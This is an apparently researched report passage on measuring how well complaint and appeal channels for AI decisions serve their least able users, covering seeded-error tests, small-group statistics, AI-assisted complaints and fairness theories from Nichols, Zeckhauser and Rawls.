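Suppose 400 people from one group receive an error. If 160 notice it, the detection rate is 40%. If 48 of those 160 report it, the filing rate is 30%, and if 24 of those 48 get it corrected, the success rate is 50%. The overall correction rate is 24 out of 400, or 6%. The operator can use the stage rates to see how many people drop out at each step.

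Some participants get correct results because otherwise somebody who objects to everything would look excellent at finding errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors but also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest, so a test that used only glaring mistakes would make a group look much better at finding errors than it is. The experts also seldom acted on the errors they noticed. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI's was wrong, hardly more than the 17% where it was right.

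The number of errors matters too. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people do diagram tasks with an AI that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used it less. Researchers who plant an error in every second answer to save money may therefore measure how people treat a system they have already learned to distrust.

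### Consent, realism and recruitment

Participants have to consent, but warning them that some results will be wrong makes them more watchful than ordinary users. A reasonable compromise is to tell them that the system can make mistakes, as many AI products already do, and explain the planted errors at the end.

Giving people a realistic reason to complain is harder. Researchers can't refuse somebody's real housing benefit as an experiment, and few people will spend an evening appealing on behalf of an imaginary applicant. Researchers could instead plant the error in the participant's own fee. They could promise £30, have the system calculate £20, see who contests it, and pay everybody in full soon afterwards. An ethics committee might accept this mild deception, although even a short delay could matter to the poorest participants. The test would also reveal little about how people respond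 to much larger losses.

Recruitment may be the most serious problem, because people who rarely complain probably rarely join studies either. Online panels are convenient but leave out anyone who isn't online. Researchers can look for participants in libraries, benefits offices and community centres, offer interviews by phone or in other languages, and pay for travel. They also have to make sure the study itself doesn't exclude people. Barocas and colleagues cite research in which many people with disabilities couldn't record and upload the speech or video samples that might have improved AI systems for people like them. They also warn that collecting data directly from people may put a greater burden on disadvantaged groups, because their members have to take part.

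Even a careful study will probably overestimate the correction rate of the least able users. For example, someone who joins the study through a charity has already found an organization that could help with a complaint, as had most of the applicants Karusala and colleagues interviewed.

### Has anyone tested an AI channel this way?

No published study appears to have followed planted errors through to correction on a live AI channel. Several studies have tested parts of the process, mostly on channels for reporting other problems.

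The phishing experiment is the most realistic test. Lain and colleagues worked with a company that sent simulated phishing emails to 14,773 employees during their normal work over 15 months and gave them a button for reporting suspicious messages. Because the researchers knew which emails were fake, they could count the employees who didn't report them. But someone who ignored an email may have recognized it and not bothered to report it, so the researchers couldn't tell from the reports alone who had recognized the emails. The experiment also gave employees nothing to correct. And an employer can run such exercises on its staff much more easily than a benefits office can on its claimants.

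*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an AI channel. The researchers showed 450 people a feed on an imitation social network, with two illegal posts among ten harmless ones. Two-thirds had help from an AI that suggested or discussed which law a post might break, and the researchers made it wrong about one of the two illegal posts. In the cases where the AI was wrong, people chose the right law 46% of the time when it recommended a law and gave its reasons, and 74% of the time when it set out arguments for and against several laws.

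This shows that researchers can plant errors in an AI reporting tool and explain them to participants afterwards. But the participants were judging posts rather than contesting a decision about themselves, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They were fluent in English and had an average age of 31. The researchers measured participants' legal knowledge and AI literacy, but used these measures mainly to check their results and didn't report how the least able participants did.

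Das NETTZ's *Between Click and Consequence* (2025) used a broader sample of 2,040 German-speaking social media users and simulated the reporting forms of several platforms. It asked participants to report posts that courts had already judged criminal, so it tested how they filed reports but not whether they would spot such posts themselves. Participants abandoned 27% of reports under the Digital Services Act, compared with 4% of those under a platform's own rules. They chose the route themselves, though, so those who took the legal one may have differed from the rest. Das NETTZ would have preferred to follow real users from seeing harmful content to the platform's decision, but considered this hardly feasible for practical and ethical reasons.

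The success rate is easier to test on live platforms. For HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025), staff at the German organization reported 301 posts that lawyers had judged very likely to be illegal. The platforms removed just under half after a simple report, and 57% after HateAid had used every available complaint and appeal. HateAid doesn't consider its sample representative. But if experts can get only 57% of such posts removed, ordinary users probably won't do much better. Researchers could test this by having people with different levels of skill report equivalent posts.

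An older American study covered more of the process and used real errors instead of planted ones. According to Hunton's *FTC study reports on inaccuracies in consumer credit reports*, 1,001 volunteers checked their own credit reports with help from a study associate, and 26% found at least one error that might affect their credit score. Researchers encouraged those who found such errors to dispute them, then checked their new reports. This is a good way to find out how many reports contain errors, but the associate's help removed much of the difference between able and less able users that a maximin evaluation needs to measure.

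### Why the lowest observed rate misleads

Suppose an operator runs a seeded-error test on 20 groups of 50 people, and the channel actually works equally well for all of them, with a correction rate of 50%. By chance, some groups will do better than others, just as 50 coin tosses seldom produce exactly 25 heads. The typical size of this variation is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

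If 20 groups of 50 people all have a true rate of 50%, the standard error of each group's result is about 7 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 results will on average be about 1.87 standard errors below the true rate, or about 37%. The operator would conclude that the channel serves that group much worse than the others, when the difference is due to chance.

The error is just as troublesome at low rates. If 20 groups of 50 all have a true rate of 5%, there is about an 80% chance that at least one group will get no corrections. An operator that used maximin on these figures might spend its whole budget on a group that has no special problem.

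The gap between the best and worst groups has the same flaw. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) tested six ways to summarize differences between groups, including this gap, and found that all of them overstate the true differences. In its simulations, the overstatement grew as the same 5,000 people were divided into more groups. An operator that measured the gap across 40 language groups and across 15 age groups could therefore conclude that language mattered more, even if the true differences were equally large.

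### How many people does a test need?

The simplest remedy is a larger sample. With 500 people in each of the 20 groups, the lowest observed rate would be about 46% on average instead of 37%. But this would require 10,000 participants, many of whom would be hard to recruit.

To tell a group with a correction rate of 5% from one with a rate of 10%, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

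n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one. With rates of 0.05 and 0.10, the formula gives about 430 people per group, all of whom must have received an error. If the system makes a mistake for only 3% of its users, researchers who waited for natural errors would have to follow more than 14,000 users in each group, which is a strong argument for planting errors instead.

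Checking one group against a fixed floor takes fewer people than comparing two groups, because only the group's own rate is uncertain. About 240 people are enough to tell a true rate of 5% from a floor of 10%. Researchers who compare many pairs of groups need larger samples, or they will find some differences by chance.

Small tests can easily miss a difference this large. If 5 out of 100 people get a correction, the 95% confidence interval (a range that would contain the true rate in about 95% of such studies) runs from about 2% to 11%. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), which compared training methods on patient data, had the same problem. Some patient groups were so small, and the outcomes so rare, that the estimates were imprecise and the study may have missed real differences.

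### Allowing for chance in small groups

The cheapest check is to test the lowest-scoring group again with new participants. The first result was the lowest of 20, so bad luck probably contributed to it. The second result isn't chosen for being low, so it gives a fair estimate of that group's rate. It doesn't prove that the group is the worst, because a worse group may have scored higher by luck the first time.

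The operator can also report an interval for the lowest rate. With 20 groups, it needs a wider interval than usual for each, at about the 99.75% level, so that all 20 intervals are likely to contain their groups' true rates. The true lowest rate should then lie between the lowest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits. If the worst group in the example got 18 corrections for 50 people, or 36%, this range would run from about 19% to 57%. Because the range includes 50%, the operator wouldn't have convincing evidence of a problem, but it couldn't rule out a serious one either.

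A hierarchical model uses the results from all the groups to improve the estimate for each. In a simple version, the estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × the group's rate + (1 − w) × the overall rate

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is how much the true rates typically differ between groups, and σ is the standard error of this group's rate. If τ is 5 percentage points, the observed rate of 36% in the group of 50 gets a weight w of about one third, and the group's estimate rises to about 45%. A larger group has a smaller σ, so with 500 people and the same observed rate, w would be about 0.83 and the estimate about 38%.

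Such models are usually more accurate on average, but they can hide poor results among the people a maximin evaluation is meant to protect. If the true correction rate for 20 deaf users is zero, the model will pull their estimate towards the average, and more strongly because the group is so small. The operator can reduce this problem by letting the model pool them with people who face similar obstacles, such as others who can't use a phone line. It should also publish the unadjusted rates. Barocas and colleagues consider such models well suited to combinations of characteristics, but warn that they often depend on strong assumptions about the data.

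Lum and colleagues offer a correction for the variance, a measure of how widely the groups' results are spread. They subtract the part that chance would produce:

corrected variance = observed variance − average of σ²

In the example with 20 equal groups, the observed variance and the average of σ² would both be about 0.005. The corrected variance is therefore about zero, which is right.

Statisticians often estimate this figure's uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples at random from the original data and repeating the calculation. Resampling adds more random variation, so Lum and colleagues subtract that too and call the result "double-corrected". In simulations with unequal groups, 95% intervals based on the uncorrected variance contained the true value only 10 to 15% of the time, while double-corrected intervals contained it 93 to 95% of the time.

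They also tried this on a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. Judging by the uncorrected intervals, the model identified high earners better in some racial and age groups than in others. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so the differences might have been due to chance. This correction helps an operator decide whether its groups differ, but it doesn't identify the worst group or estimate that group's rate. An operator that uses maximin or a floor rule therefore also needs one of the other methods.

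### Scores that don't need named groups

An operator could instead average over the worst-served 10% of people, whoever they are. It can't do this with outcomes, because a correction either happens or doesn't. Any channel that corrects errors for fewer than 90% of people would score zero, since everyone in its worst-served tenth would have received no correction.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, avoid this problem by averaging expected results instead of actual ones. Their method is for prediction models, but it would also work for channels. The operator chooses some user characteristics, such as age, reading score and device. It uses half of its data to train a model that predicts each person's chance of a correction from these characteristics. It then applies the model to the other half and averages the lowest 10% of the predicted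 chances. Li and colleagues also adjust for errors in the predictions.

Suppose the model makes these predictions for 1,000 people:

| Predicted chance of a correction | People |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50 |
| 3% | 50 |
| 10% | 100 |
| 25% | 800 |

The average is 21.2% over everyone, 6% over the worst-served 20%, and 2% over the worst-served 10%. If the predictions are right, no group defined by these characteristics that makes up at least 10% of users can average below 2%. So the operator doesn't have to guess which combination of age, reading and device causes the most trouble.

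The operator still has to choose the size of the tail. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, Li and colleagues suggest 5%, because that was the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. At that size, the model's error was up to six times its average error. The operator can also set the lowest acceptable average and find the smallest tail that meets it. With a minimum of 5%, the channel in the table passes for every group that makes up at least 16% of users, since the 160 worst-served people have an average chance of 5%. A share lower than 16% would mean that the channel also serves smaller groups acceptably.

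Tail averages can be a better guide to future performance than ordinary averages. Li and colleagues compared four models that classify satellite images, all about 60% accurate on images taken up to 2013. One had the best average loss, but another, based on the CLIP image model, did better on the worst-served subpopulations. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based model was 56% accurate overall and 38% accurate for Africa, where all the models did worst. The model with the best average loss dropped to 51% overall and 31% for Africa.

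A tail average can show only the differences that Z captures. If the operator doesn't record whether people can read the form, the model will give readers and non-readers of the same age the same prediction, which will hide the non-readers' low rate. The score also doesn't show what went wrong, so the operator still has to look at who is in the tail before it can help them.

### How an operator could game the score

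An operator can raise its worst group's score without helping anyone by merging that group with a better-served one. Suppose 60 people can't read the form and have a correction rate of 2%, while 540 others aren't fluent in the language but can read the form, and have a rate of 24%. If the operator reports all 600 as "non-native speakers", their combined rate is 21.8%. The operator could also leave out the 60 on the grounds that they are too few to analyse. Lum and colleagues warn that leaving out small groups may marginalize them further.

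Such changes are hard to police because operators can have honest reasons for them. If the operator in the earlier example divided its 1,000 participants into 5 groups instead of 20, the lowest observed rate would rise from about 37% to about 46% on average. This is closer to the true rate of 50%, so the operator could fairly say the measurement was more accurate. But merging the groups would also hide a group that really was doing badly.

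The operator should therefore choose its groups, and the rules for merging them, before it sees any results. It could merge groups only if their members face the same obstacle. For example, Tamil speakers and Somali speakers could share a group if the form isn't available in either language, but they couldn't be grouped with people who can read the form. For a tail average, the operator should fix the characteristics in advance and publish the score for a range of tail sizes, so that it can't pick the size that gives the best score.

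An operator could also cheat on a seeded-error test by planting only obvious errors, recruiting the most able members of each group or giving special treatment to reports that it recognizes as part of the test. An outside evaluator would make this harder. Barocas and colleagues think that outsiders' results may be more credible, but they point out that outsiders often have fewer resources and can't see inside the system. The outsider could choose the groups and errors and recruit the participants, while the operator provides access to the channel and its records. If the operator later wants to merge two groups, it can publish the results with the groups separate and combined.

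## Does making it easier to complain help the least able users?

An operator that finds its least able users rarely get corrections will probably start by making it easier to complain, perhaps by shortening the form or offering a chatbot that writes the complaint. But able users can use the shorter form and the chatbot too. If they send many more complaints and the operator doesn't hire more reviewers, the least able users may end up worse off. Some economists also argue that a little hassle is useful because it discourages people who have little to gain.

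### The case for a difficult form

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, studied how a government can direct benefits to the people who need them most when it can't observe need directly. One of their answers is an "ordeal", a burden that helps nobody in itself, such as a tedious procedure. Suppose one person would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another would gain only 10. If applying reduces each person's well-being by 11 units, the first still gains 89 overall and applies, while the second would lose 1 and doesn't. The government learns who needs the benefit more without investigating either of them.

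The same reasoning could justify a demanding complaints form. A customer whose bank wrongly refused her a mortgage will spend an hour on the form, but one who disliked the tone of the bank's chatbot won't, so reviewers have more time for the mortgage complaint.

An ordeal works only if it deters the right people. Nichols and Zeckhauser say that it must burden impostors substantially more than it burdens the intended recipients. A complicated form could easily do the opposite. Suppose a man who reads poorly would gain 100 units from correcting a wrong refusal but lose 120 by filling in the form, because he has to take a day off work and find somebody to help him. A graduate with a trivial complaint would gain 10 units and lose 5, so the same form would deter him but not her.

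### What happened when benefit offices closed

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, tested the theory on American disability benefits. Staff at the Social Security Administration's field offices help people apply but don't decide whose condition qualifies, so when the agency closed some of these offices, applying became harder without the rules changing. Deshpande and Li compared areas whose nearest office had closed with areas whose nearest office would close several years later.

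After the closures, applications fell by 10% and new awards by 16%, and both were still down two years later. Awards should have fallen by less than applications if the extra hassle had mainly deterred people who didn't qualify. The average zip code lost 3.3 applications and 2.6 awards per quarter, so about four in five of the missing applicants would have qualified, assuming that people who still applied were as likely to succeed as before. If some of those people sent weaker applications because nobody helped them, fewer of the missing applicants would have qualified, but the closures would also have harmed the people who applied without help.

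| Group | Fall in applications |
|---|---|
| Never approved | 4.8% |
| Refused at first, approved on appeal | 34% |
| Approved at once, recovery possible | 17% |
| Approved at once, recovery not expected | 3.3% |
| Did not finish high school | 14% |
| High school graduates | 7% |
| College graduates | 5% |

The largest fall was among people who would have needed an appeal to get their benefits, the group an appeals channel exists for. Some of this fall may come from people who still applied but gave up after the first refusal, since they would count as never approved. Deshpande and Li assume that the closures didn't move people between categories in this way.

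The most severely ill applicants hardly changed their behaviour. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute explains in its summary that their poor health left them with few other uses for their time. The ordeal therefore let through some of the people with the greatest need, but it also stopped many others who qualified.

A few people applied another way. Online applications rose by 14%, mostly because of high school graduates, and the number of applicants with a representative rose by 26% from a low base. But the website was a poor substitute for people with less education. Deshpande and Li calculate that applicants gave up benefits as if their time were worth $100 an hour, although they had earned only about $15,000 a year before applying. This suggests that the hassle deterred people more than the lost time alone would explain.

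Other experiments have found that friction can screen out people who need help less. Deshpande and Li describe one in Indonesia, in which Alatas and colleagues made households apply in person for a welfare programme instead of enrolling them automatically. This deterred richer households more than poorer ones. In another, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo helped Americans enrol in a food programme, and those who joined as a result were healthier and entitled to less than other recipients. The kind of burden probably explains the difference. Queuing in person costs a well-paid worker more than a poor one, while a medical questionnaire is hardest for people who struggle with paperwork. Deshpande and Li show that Nichols and Zeckhauser's own theory can give the opposite result if applying takes mental effort instead of time.

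Most AI complaint forms take mental effort, so the disability study is probably the better guide to their effects. But whether the closures it examined were worthwhile depends on whom the programme is meant to help. Using the government's own standard of who qualifies, Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved. The closures would have been worthwhile if only the most severely disabled people deserved benefits.

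### Does a chatbot help people win?

A chatbot can take over much of the mental effort of writing a complaint. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) studied what difference this makes, using 1,134,512 complaints made to the CFPB, the American consumer finance agency, from March 2015 to March 2024. They used a commercial detection tool to estimate how likely it was that AI had helped write each complaint. The share rated at least 99% likely rose from almost zero before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 9.8% in March 2024.

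After ChatGPT's release, companies granted relief, such as a refund, in 49.3% of the complaints that AI had probably helped to write, compared with 39.9% of those that people had probably written alone. This gap doesn't measure AI's effect, because the people who used it may have been more persistent or had stronger cases.

Shin and colleagues therefore used instrumental variables. An instrumental variable here is something that affects whether people use AI, and affects whether they get relief only through that use. The two variables were the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home, both measured by zip code with data from before ChatGPT. People were more likely to use AI for their complaints where either share was higher.

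Suppose two areas are alike except that more people in the second speak another language at home. In the first, 5% of complainants use AI and 40.0% get relief. In the second, 15% use AI and 40.7% get relief. If AI is the only reason for the difference in relief, then 10 more AI users per 100 complainants led to 0.7 more successes, so AI raised each user's chance of relief by 7 percentage points.

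Shin and colleagues used a more elaborate calculation, in which they predicted each person's AI use from the two shares, then estimated the chance of relief while controlling for the part of AI use they couldn't predict. They also adjusted for local income and education, the type of problem and the content of the complaint. They estimate that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.9 to 8.9.

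The estimate would be wrong if areas with more internet access or more languages got different results for some other reason. Shin and colleagues checked 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT and found that neither was significantly linked to relief. This makes another explanation less likely, though something else could have changed in those areas after 2022.

They also found evidence that people who used AI would have been less likely than similar complainants to succeed without it. This fits with early use, which was highest in areas where more people spoke other languages at home. Shin and colleagues conclude that language models may act as an "equalizer". But they inferred this from the part of AI use that their model couldn't predict, and didn't measure anyone's writing or education. Everyone they studied had also noticed a problem and filed a complaint, which most of the least able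 users may never do.

To find out why AI helped, Shin and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,010 participants, who imagined that they handled complaints for a company. Some complaints were originals from the CFPB, and ChatGPT had edited others to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to offer money. Editing raised the rating by 0.31 points in the first experiment and 0.32 in the second, whose participants had worked in finance. It raised the rating by 0.17 in the third, which used other complaints and kept the edited ones about as long as the originals.

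The changes are small and the decisions were hypothetical, but they suggest that a well-written complaint is more likely to win money than a poorly written one with the same facts. If a company has a limited budget for refunds, some of this gain may come at the expense of people who write without help. Shin and colleagues recommend that regulators build AI assistance into their complaint portals, so that people don't have to find it themselves, and check whether companies treat complaints with similar facts alike. They also warn that companies may start to give less weight to complaints that look AI-written. If the people who use AI are otherwise less likely to succeed, this would hurt them most.

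A better chance of success also does little for people who rarely file complaints. In the worked example at the start, raising the least able users' success rate by 6.9 points would raise their correction rate from 1% to about 1.1%. AI would help them more if it encouraged complaints from people who otherwise wouldn't file one, but Shin and colleagues couldn't tell how often this happened.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated how much of the text in 687,241 CFPB complaints came from AI. By the third quarter of 2024, the share was 19.9% in areas with fewer graduates than their state's median and 17.4% in areas with more. Even this small difference is encouraging, because new technology usually spreads first among the educated. The gap between town and country was larger and in the usual direction,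 at 18.2% in highly urban areas and 10.9% elsewhere.

These figures describe areas, so the AI users in a less educated area could still be the graduates who live there. The figures also cover only the text of complaints that people sent. If the least educated residents sent none, the share of AI-written text would be the same whether or not they had ever used a chatbot.

### A surge of complaints

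Many public bodies now blame AI for more work than they can handle. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) narrowed 2,288 possible cases to 84, from 11 jurisdictions, in which AI seemed to have strained a government service by increasing the number or complexity of requests. Each case had to have a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement from officials or another reputable source that AI was responsible. Officials blamed AI in 58 cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26.

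Requests had become more complex in 76 of the cases and more numerous in 50. Some German social courts reported a 55% rise in cases in 2025, which they largely attributed to AI. Some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that these claimants had become more likely to win, so the advantage that AI gave American bank customers may not extend to courts.

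In Britain, complaints to the housing ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, according to Сизов (2026), in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*. Most complaints are now up to ten times as long as before, according to a local government lawyers' organisation cited in 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026). Staff must also check for invented facts and for foreign court rulings that don't apply in Britain. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’* reports that staff have no extra budget for this work. Newport City Council in Wales expects its "wave" of AI-assisted complaints to keep growing, according to Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*.

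None of this shows how much of the increase AI caused. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claims, because changes in policy or the economy also affect demand, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT. For example, Сизов reports that complaints to the CFPB have grown fivefold since 2022, but Shin and colleagues date the start of the rise to around January 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November. On the other hand, Schmitz and colleagues probably missed some surges, because they included only those that somebody had publicly blamed on AI.

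The fastest way to deal with a surge is to make complaining harder again. Within weeks, a government can introduce a fee, limit how many requests each person sends or require appointments, while redesigning a service can take years. Governments had taken such steps in 14 of the 84 cases. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to work in most cases, but warn that fees and limits disproportionately deter people who are poor, vulnerable or bad with computers. A £20 fee may stop a tenant with a strong complaint while barely affecting a well-paid professional with a weak one.

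Some forms of friction may do less harm than others. According to 凤凰网, some British bodies now limit the length of complaints or require a fixed template. A word limit mostly affects people who send 200 pages and is unlikely to trouble someone who would write half a page, so it comes closer than a fee to meeting Nichols and Zeckhauser's condition.

### When reviewers can't keep up

Suppose an operator's reviewers can handle 1,000 cases a month. They receive 950 from able users and 50 from the least able, and review them all. The operator then makes complaining easier. Able users now file 3,800 cases a month and the least able file 100. If the reviewers choose 1,000 of the 3,900 cases at random, they will review about 974 from able users and 26 from the least able (1,000 × 100 ÷ 3,900).

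When complaining gets easier, the least able users file twice as many cases, but reviewers look at about half as many of their cases as before. To keep their 50 reviews, these users would have to file four times as many cases, as the able users do. The number of reviewers stays the same, so the total number of reviews does too, and 24 reviews move from the least able users to the able ones.

An operator that looked only at the average might call this a success. If reviewers find in favour of 80% of able users and 50% of the least able, as in the earlier example, they correct 792 errors a month after the change, up from 785. If the new complaints are also longer and take 50% more time to read, the reviewers will get through only 667 cases, about 17 of them from the least able users.

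Taking cases in order instead of at random wouldn't help for long. The backlog would grow by 2,900 cases a month, so somebody who complained a year later would wait almost three years. The disability study suggests that people with valid complaints would be more likely to give up. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to congestion at the remaining offices and only 4% to the longer drive. Even around those neighbouring offices, which had stayed open, applications fell by 4.6% and awards by 9.3%, so people who qualified were again more likely to drop out.

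### Who gets the reviewers' time?

The operator could reserve some reviews for the least able users or pay people to help them complain. The table assumes that helpers use as much staff time as 100 reviews and double the least able users' filings to 200. It leaves the success rates unchanged, although good helpers would probably raise them. Each cell gives the figure for able users, then for the least able.

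| Policy | Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | Total corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 950 / 50 | 760 / 25 | 785 |
| Random choice | 974 / 26 | 779 / 13 | 792 |
| 100 reviews reserved | 900 / 100 | 720 / 50 | 770 |
| Helpers, random choice | 855 / 45 | 684 / 23 | 707 |
| Helpers, 200 reviews reserved | 700 / 200 | 560 / 100 | 660 |

Reserving 100 reviews gives the least able users 37 more corrections than random choice does, but gives able users 59 fewer. That is a fairly good trade-off for an operator that cares about its worst-served group, but a bad one if the operator wants to correct as many errors as possible.

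Deciding who may use the reserved reviews is harder. If the operator asks people to tick a box to say they find forms difficult, able users will soon learn to tick it, and their chatbots may do it for them. Nichols and Zeckhauser's reasoning is more useful here than it was for the form. The operator could reserve the reviews for people who complain by phone or at a local office. People who can't use the website may be glad to wait half an hour in a queue, but those who can send a complaint from a laptop in two minutes have little reason to. If the online backlog reaches three years, though, able users will join the queue too.

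Helpers do little by themselves when reviewers are overloaded. In the table, they bring in 100 extra cases from the least able users, but when cases are chosen at random, more than three-quarters of that group's cases go unread. When helpers are combined with reserved reviews, the least able users get four times as many corrections as in the month before the surge, but everyone else is left much worse off. There is good reason to think helpers can bring people in. The field offices gave this kind of help, and when they closed, the least educated applicants dropped out most. In the earlier research that Deshpande and Li review, intensive assistance had large effects on whether people claimed, while electronic filing had small effects or none. Helpers such as the case managers near Boston can also keep track of deadlines and deal with officials, which takes more than a well-written letter.

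Group complaints save reviewers' time when many people have the same problem. Suppose that a single fault causes 1,500 of the able users' cases and 40 of the least able users' cases. If one review settles all of them, reviewers have time for about 42% of the remaining cases, including 25 of the least able users' other 60. The least able users then get answers in 65 of their 100 cases, compared with 26 under random choice. The operator can also correct the fault for people who never complained.

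The operator may group cases that only look alike. Chatbots often give different people's complaints similar wording, so a reviewer could easily mistake complaints about 40 separate errors for copies of one letter. Some authorities in Germany and Japan have already dismissed responses to public consultations in batches, according to Schmitz and colleagues. A group procedure should therefore let people take their case out of the group if its facts are different.

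If the operator had the capacity to review all 3,900 cases, the groups would not be in conflict, because the least able users would get their 100 reviews without taking any from others. Public bodies had introduced AI tools to help with the work in 21 of Schmitz and colleagues' cases, mostly for a single step such as sorting or summarizing. More ambitious uses may be illegal where the law requires a human decision. They could also be self-defeating if the AI that reviews an appeal tends to make the same mistakes as the AI that made the decision.

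### Correcting errors without a complaint

An operator can also look for errors and correct them whether or not anyone has complained, as Michigan did when it re-examined its automated fraud findings. Such audits help people who would fail to notice an error or fill in a form. Governments can similarly provide some services without waiting for an application. Schmitz and colleagues list this among the ways to redesign a service, but warn that redesigns need a large investment and can take years.

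Reviewers must check many decisions in a random audit to find an isolated error. If 5% of decisions are wrong, they check 20 on average to find one error. In the example above, they correct one error for every two appeals they review from the least able users. To match that rate, the operator would have to audit types of decisions that are wrong about half the time, such as those based on incomplete income records. Audits become much more efficient if an error comes from a wider fault, because the operator can then correct every decision it affected.

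If audits and complaints are independent of each other, a person harmed by an error gets it corrected by one or the other with this probability:

total correction rate = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − av)

Here c is the channel's correction rate, a is the share of decisions that the operator audits, and v is the share of errors that auditors can recognize from the records. In the worked example at the start, c was 24% for able users and 1% for the least able. If the operator audits 5% of decisions and auditors can recognize every error, the total correction rate rises to 27.8% for able users and about 6% for the least able. Able users are then less than five times as likely as the least able to get a correction, instead of 24 times as likely. With a floor of 5%, the whole system would pass, although the channel alone would fail at 1%.

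This makes the channel's own score a less important measure of how well the operator treats people. A wrongly refused applicant has little reason to care whether an audit or an appeal corrected the mistake. Judging the operator only by its channel could even discourage good audits. Auditors tend to find and correct the errors that are easiest to prove, which leaves complaints that are harder to win. The channel's correction rate may then fall even though fewer people are left with an error. An evaluator should therefore count corrections from both audits and appeals, as a share of everyone harmed.

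But audits can replace a channel only for errors that auditors can detect from the records. If a loan applicant's file lists a debt she has already paid, an auditor who has only the file will conclude that the lender was right to refuse her. If auditors can recognize only 40% of errors, the least able users' total chance of a correction in the example is 3%, below the 5% floor. For the other 60% of errors, their chance is still the 1% that the channel gives them.

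The operator also decides what its auditors look for and whether to act on what they find. Australia's welfare department could tell from its own data, without an audit, that Robodebt's method was unsound, but it kept using the method for years.

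## Should the worst-off user or the average user set the standard?

An operator that reserves some of its reviews for the least able users may correct fewer errors in total. In the earlier example, those users gained 37 corrections and able users lost 59. Two people can agree on both figures and still disagree about whether the exchange is fair. Philosophers have debated the more general question of how much a gain to the worst-off should count against a larger loss to everybody else for over fifty years. Courts and legislatures have had to decide it for hearings, sales practices and complaint forms, and they haven't all given the same answer.

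### Rawls and the veil of ignorance

The best-known argument for putting the worst-off first comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They want to do well for themselves but don't know whether they will be rich or poor, talented or not, so they can't tilt the rules in their own favour. Rawls argued that they would choose cautiously, because they would have no sound basis for estimating their chances and some possible outcomes would be intolerable. They would accept an inequality only if it worked to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, which Rawls called the difference principle.

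We can imagine the same choice for a complaint channel. Someone who doesn't know whether she will be a lawyer or a recent immigrant who can't read the form has a reason to care how the channel treats the immigrant. But Rawls limited the principle in ways that make it hard to apply here. The philosopher Derek Parfit explains in *Equality or Priority?* (1995) that the principle covers only the basic structure of society and works alongside other principles that require equal liberty and equality of opportunity. Like maximin evaluation, it also concerns a representative member of the worst-off group, not the unluckiest individual.

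The basic structure consists of society's major institutions, such as the constitution, the legal forms of property and the organization of the economy. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) uses two tests from Rawls to decide what else belongs to it. One is whether, without regulation, many separate decisions would add up to inequalities that threaten people's equal standing. The other is whether the practice profoundly affects people's chances in life. Gabriel argues that AI systems in welfare, credit and criminal justice now pass both tests, so designers should choose the available design that does most for the worst-off. For other AI systems, Gabriel finds the case inconclusive.

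An appeals channel for housing benefit therefore has a good claim to qualify because it helps determine who gets the benefit, but a feedback button on a shopping assistant doesn't. It is less clear whether a bank's channel for refused loans qualifies, partly because philosophers disagree about whether private companies belong to the basic structure. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, some think it includes only institutions that can legally coerce people, which would exclude the bank.

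Even if Rawls's difference principle applies to a channel, the people it protects may not be the channel's least able users. The principle gives priority to those with the poorest prospects in society as a whole. A wealthy widow with dementia may be unable to contest a frozen bank account, while a poor student may write an excellent appeal. The difference principle would give priority to the student, whereas maximin evaluation, which judges the channel by its least able user, would give it to the widow.

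The widow may have a stronger claim under Rawls's principle of equal liberty. The principle covers the rights that belong to the rule of law, and Gabriel notes that it requires institutions to apply their rules effectively and impartially. A right of appeal that only good readers can use arguably fails this requirement. This supports giving everyone a fair chance to use the channel, but it doesn't imply that the operator should rank channels by their lowest correction rate.

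### Harsanyi's objection

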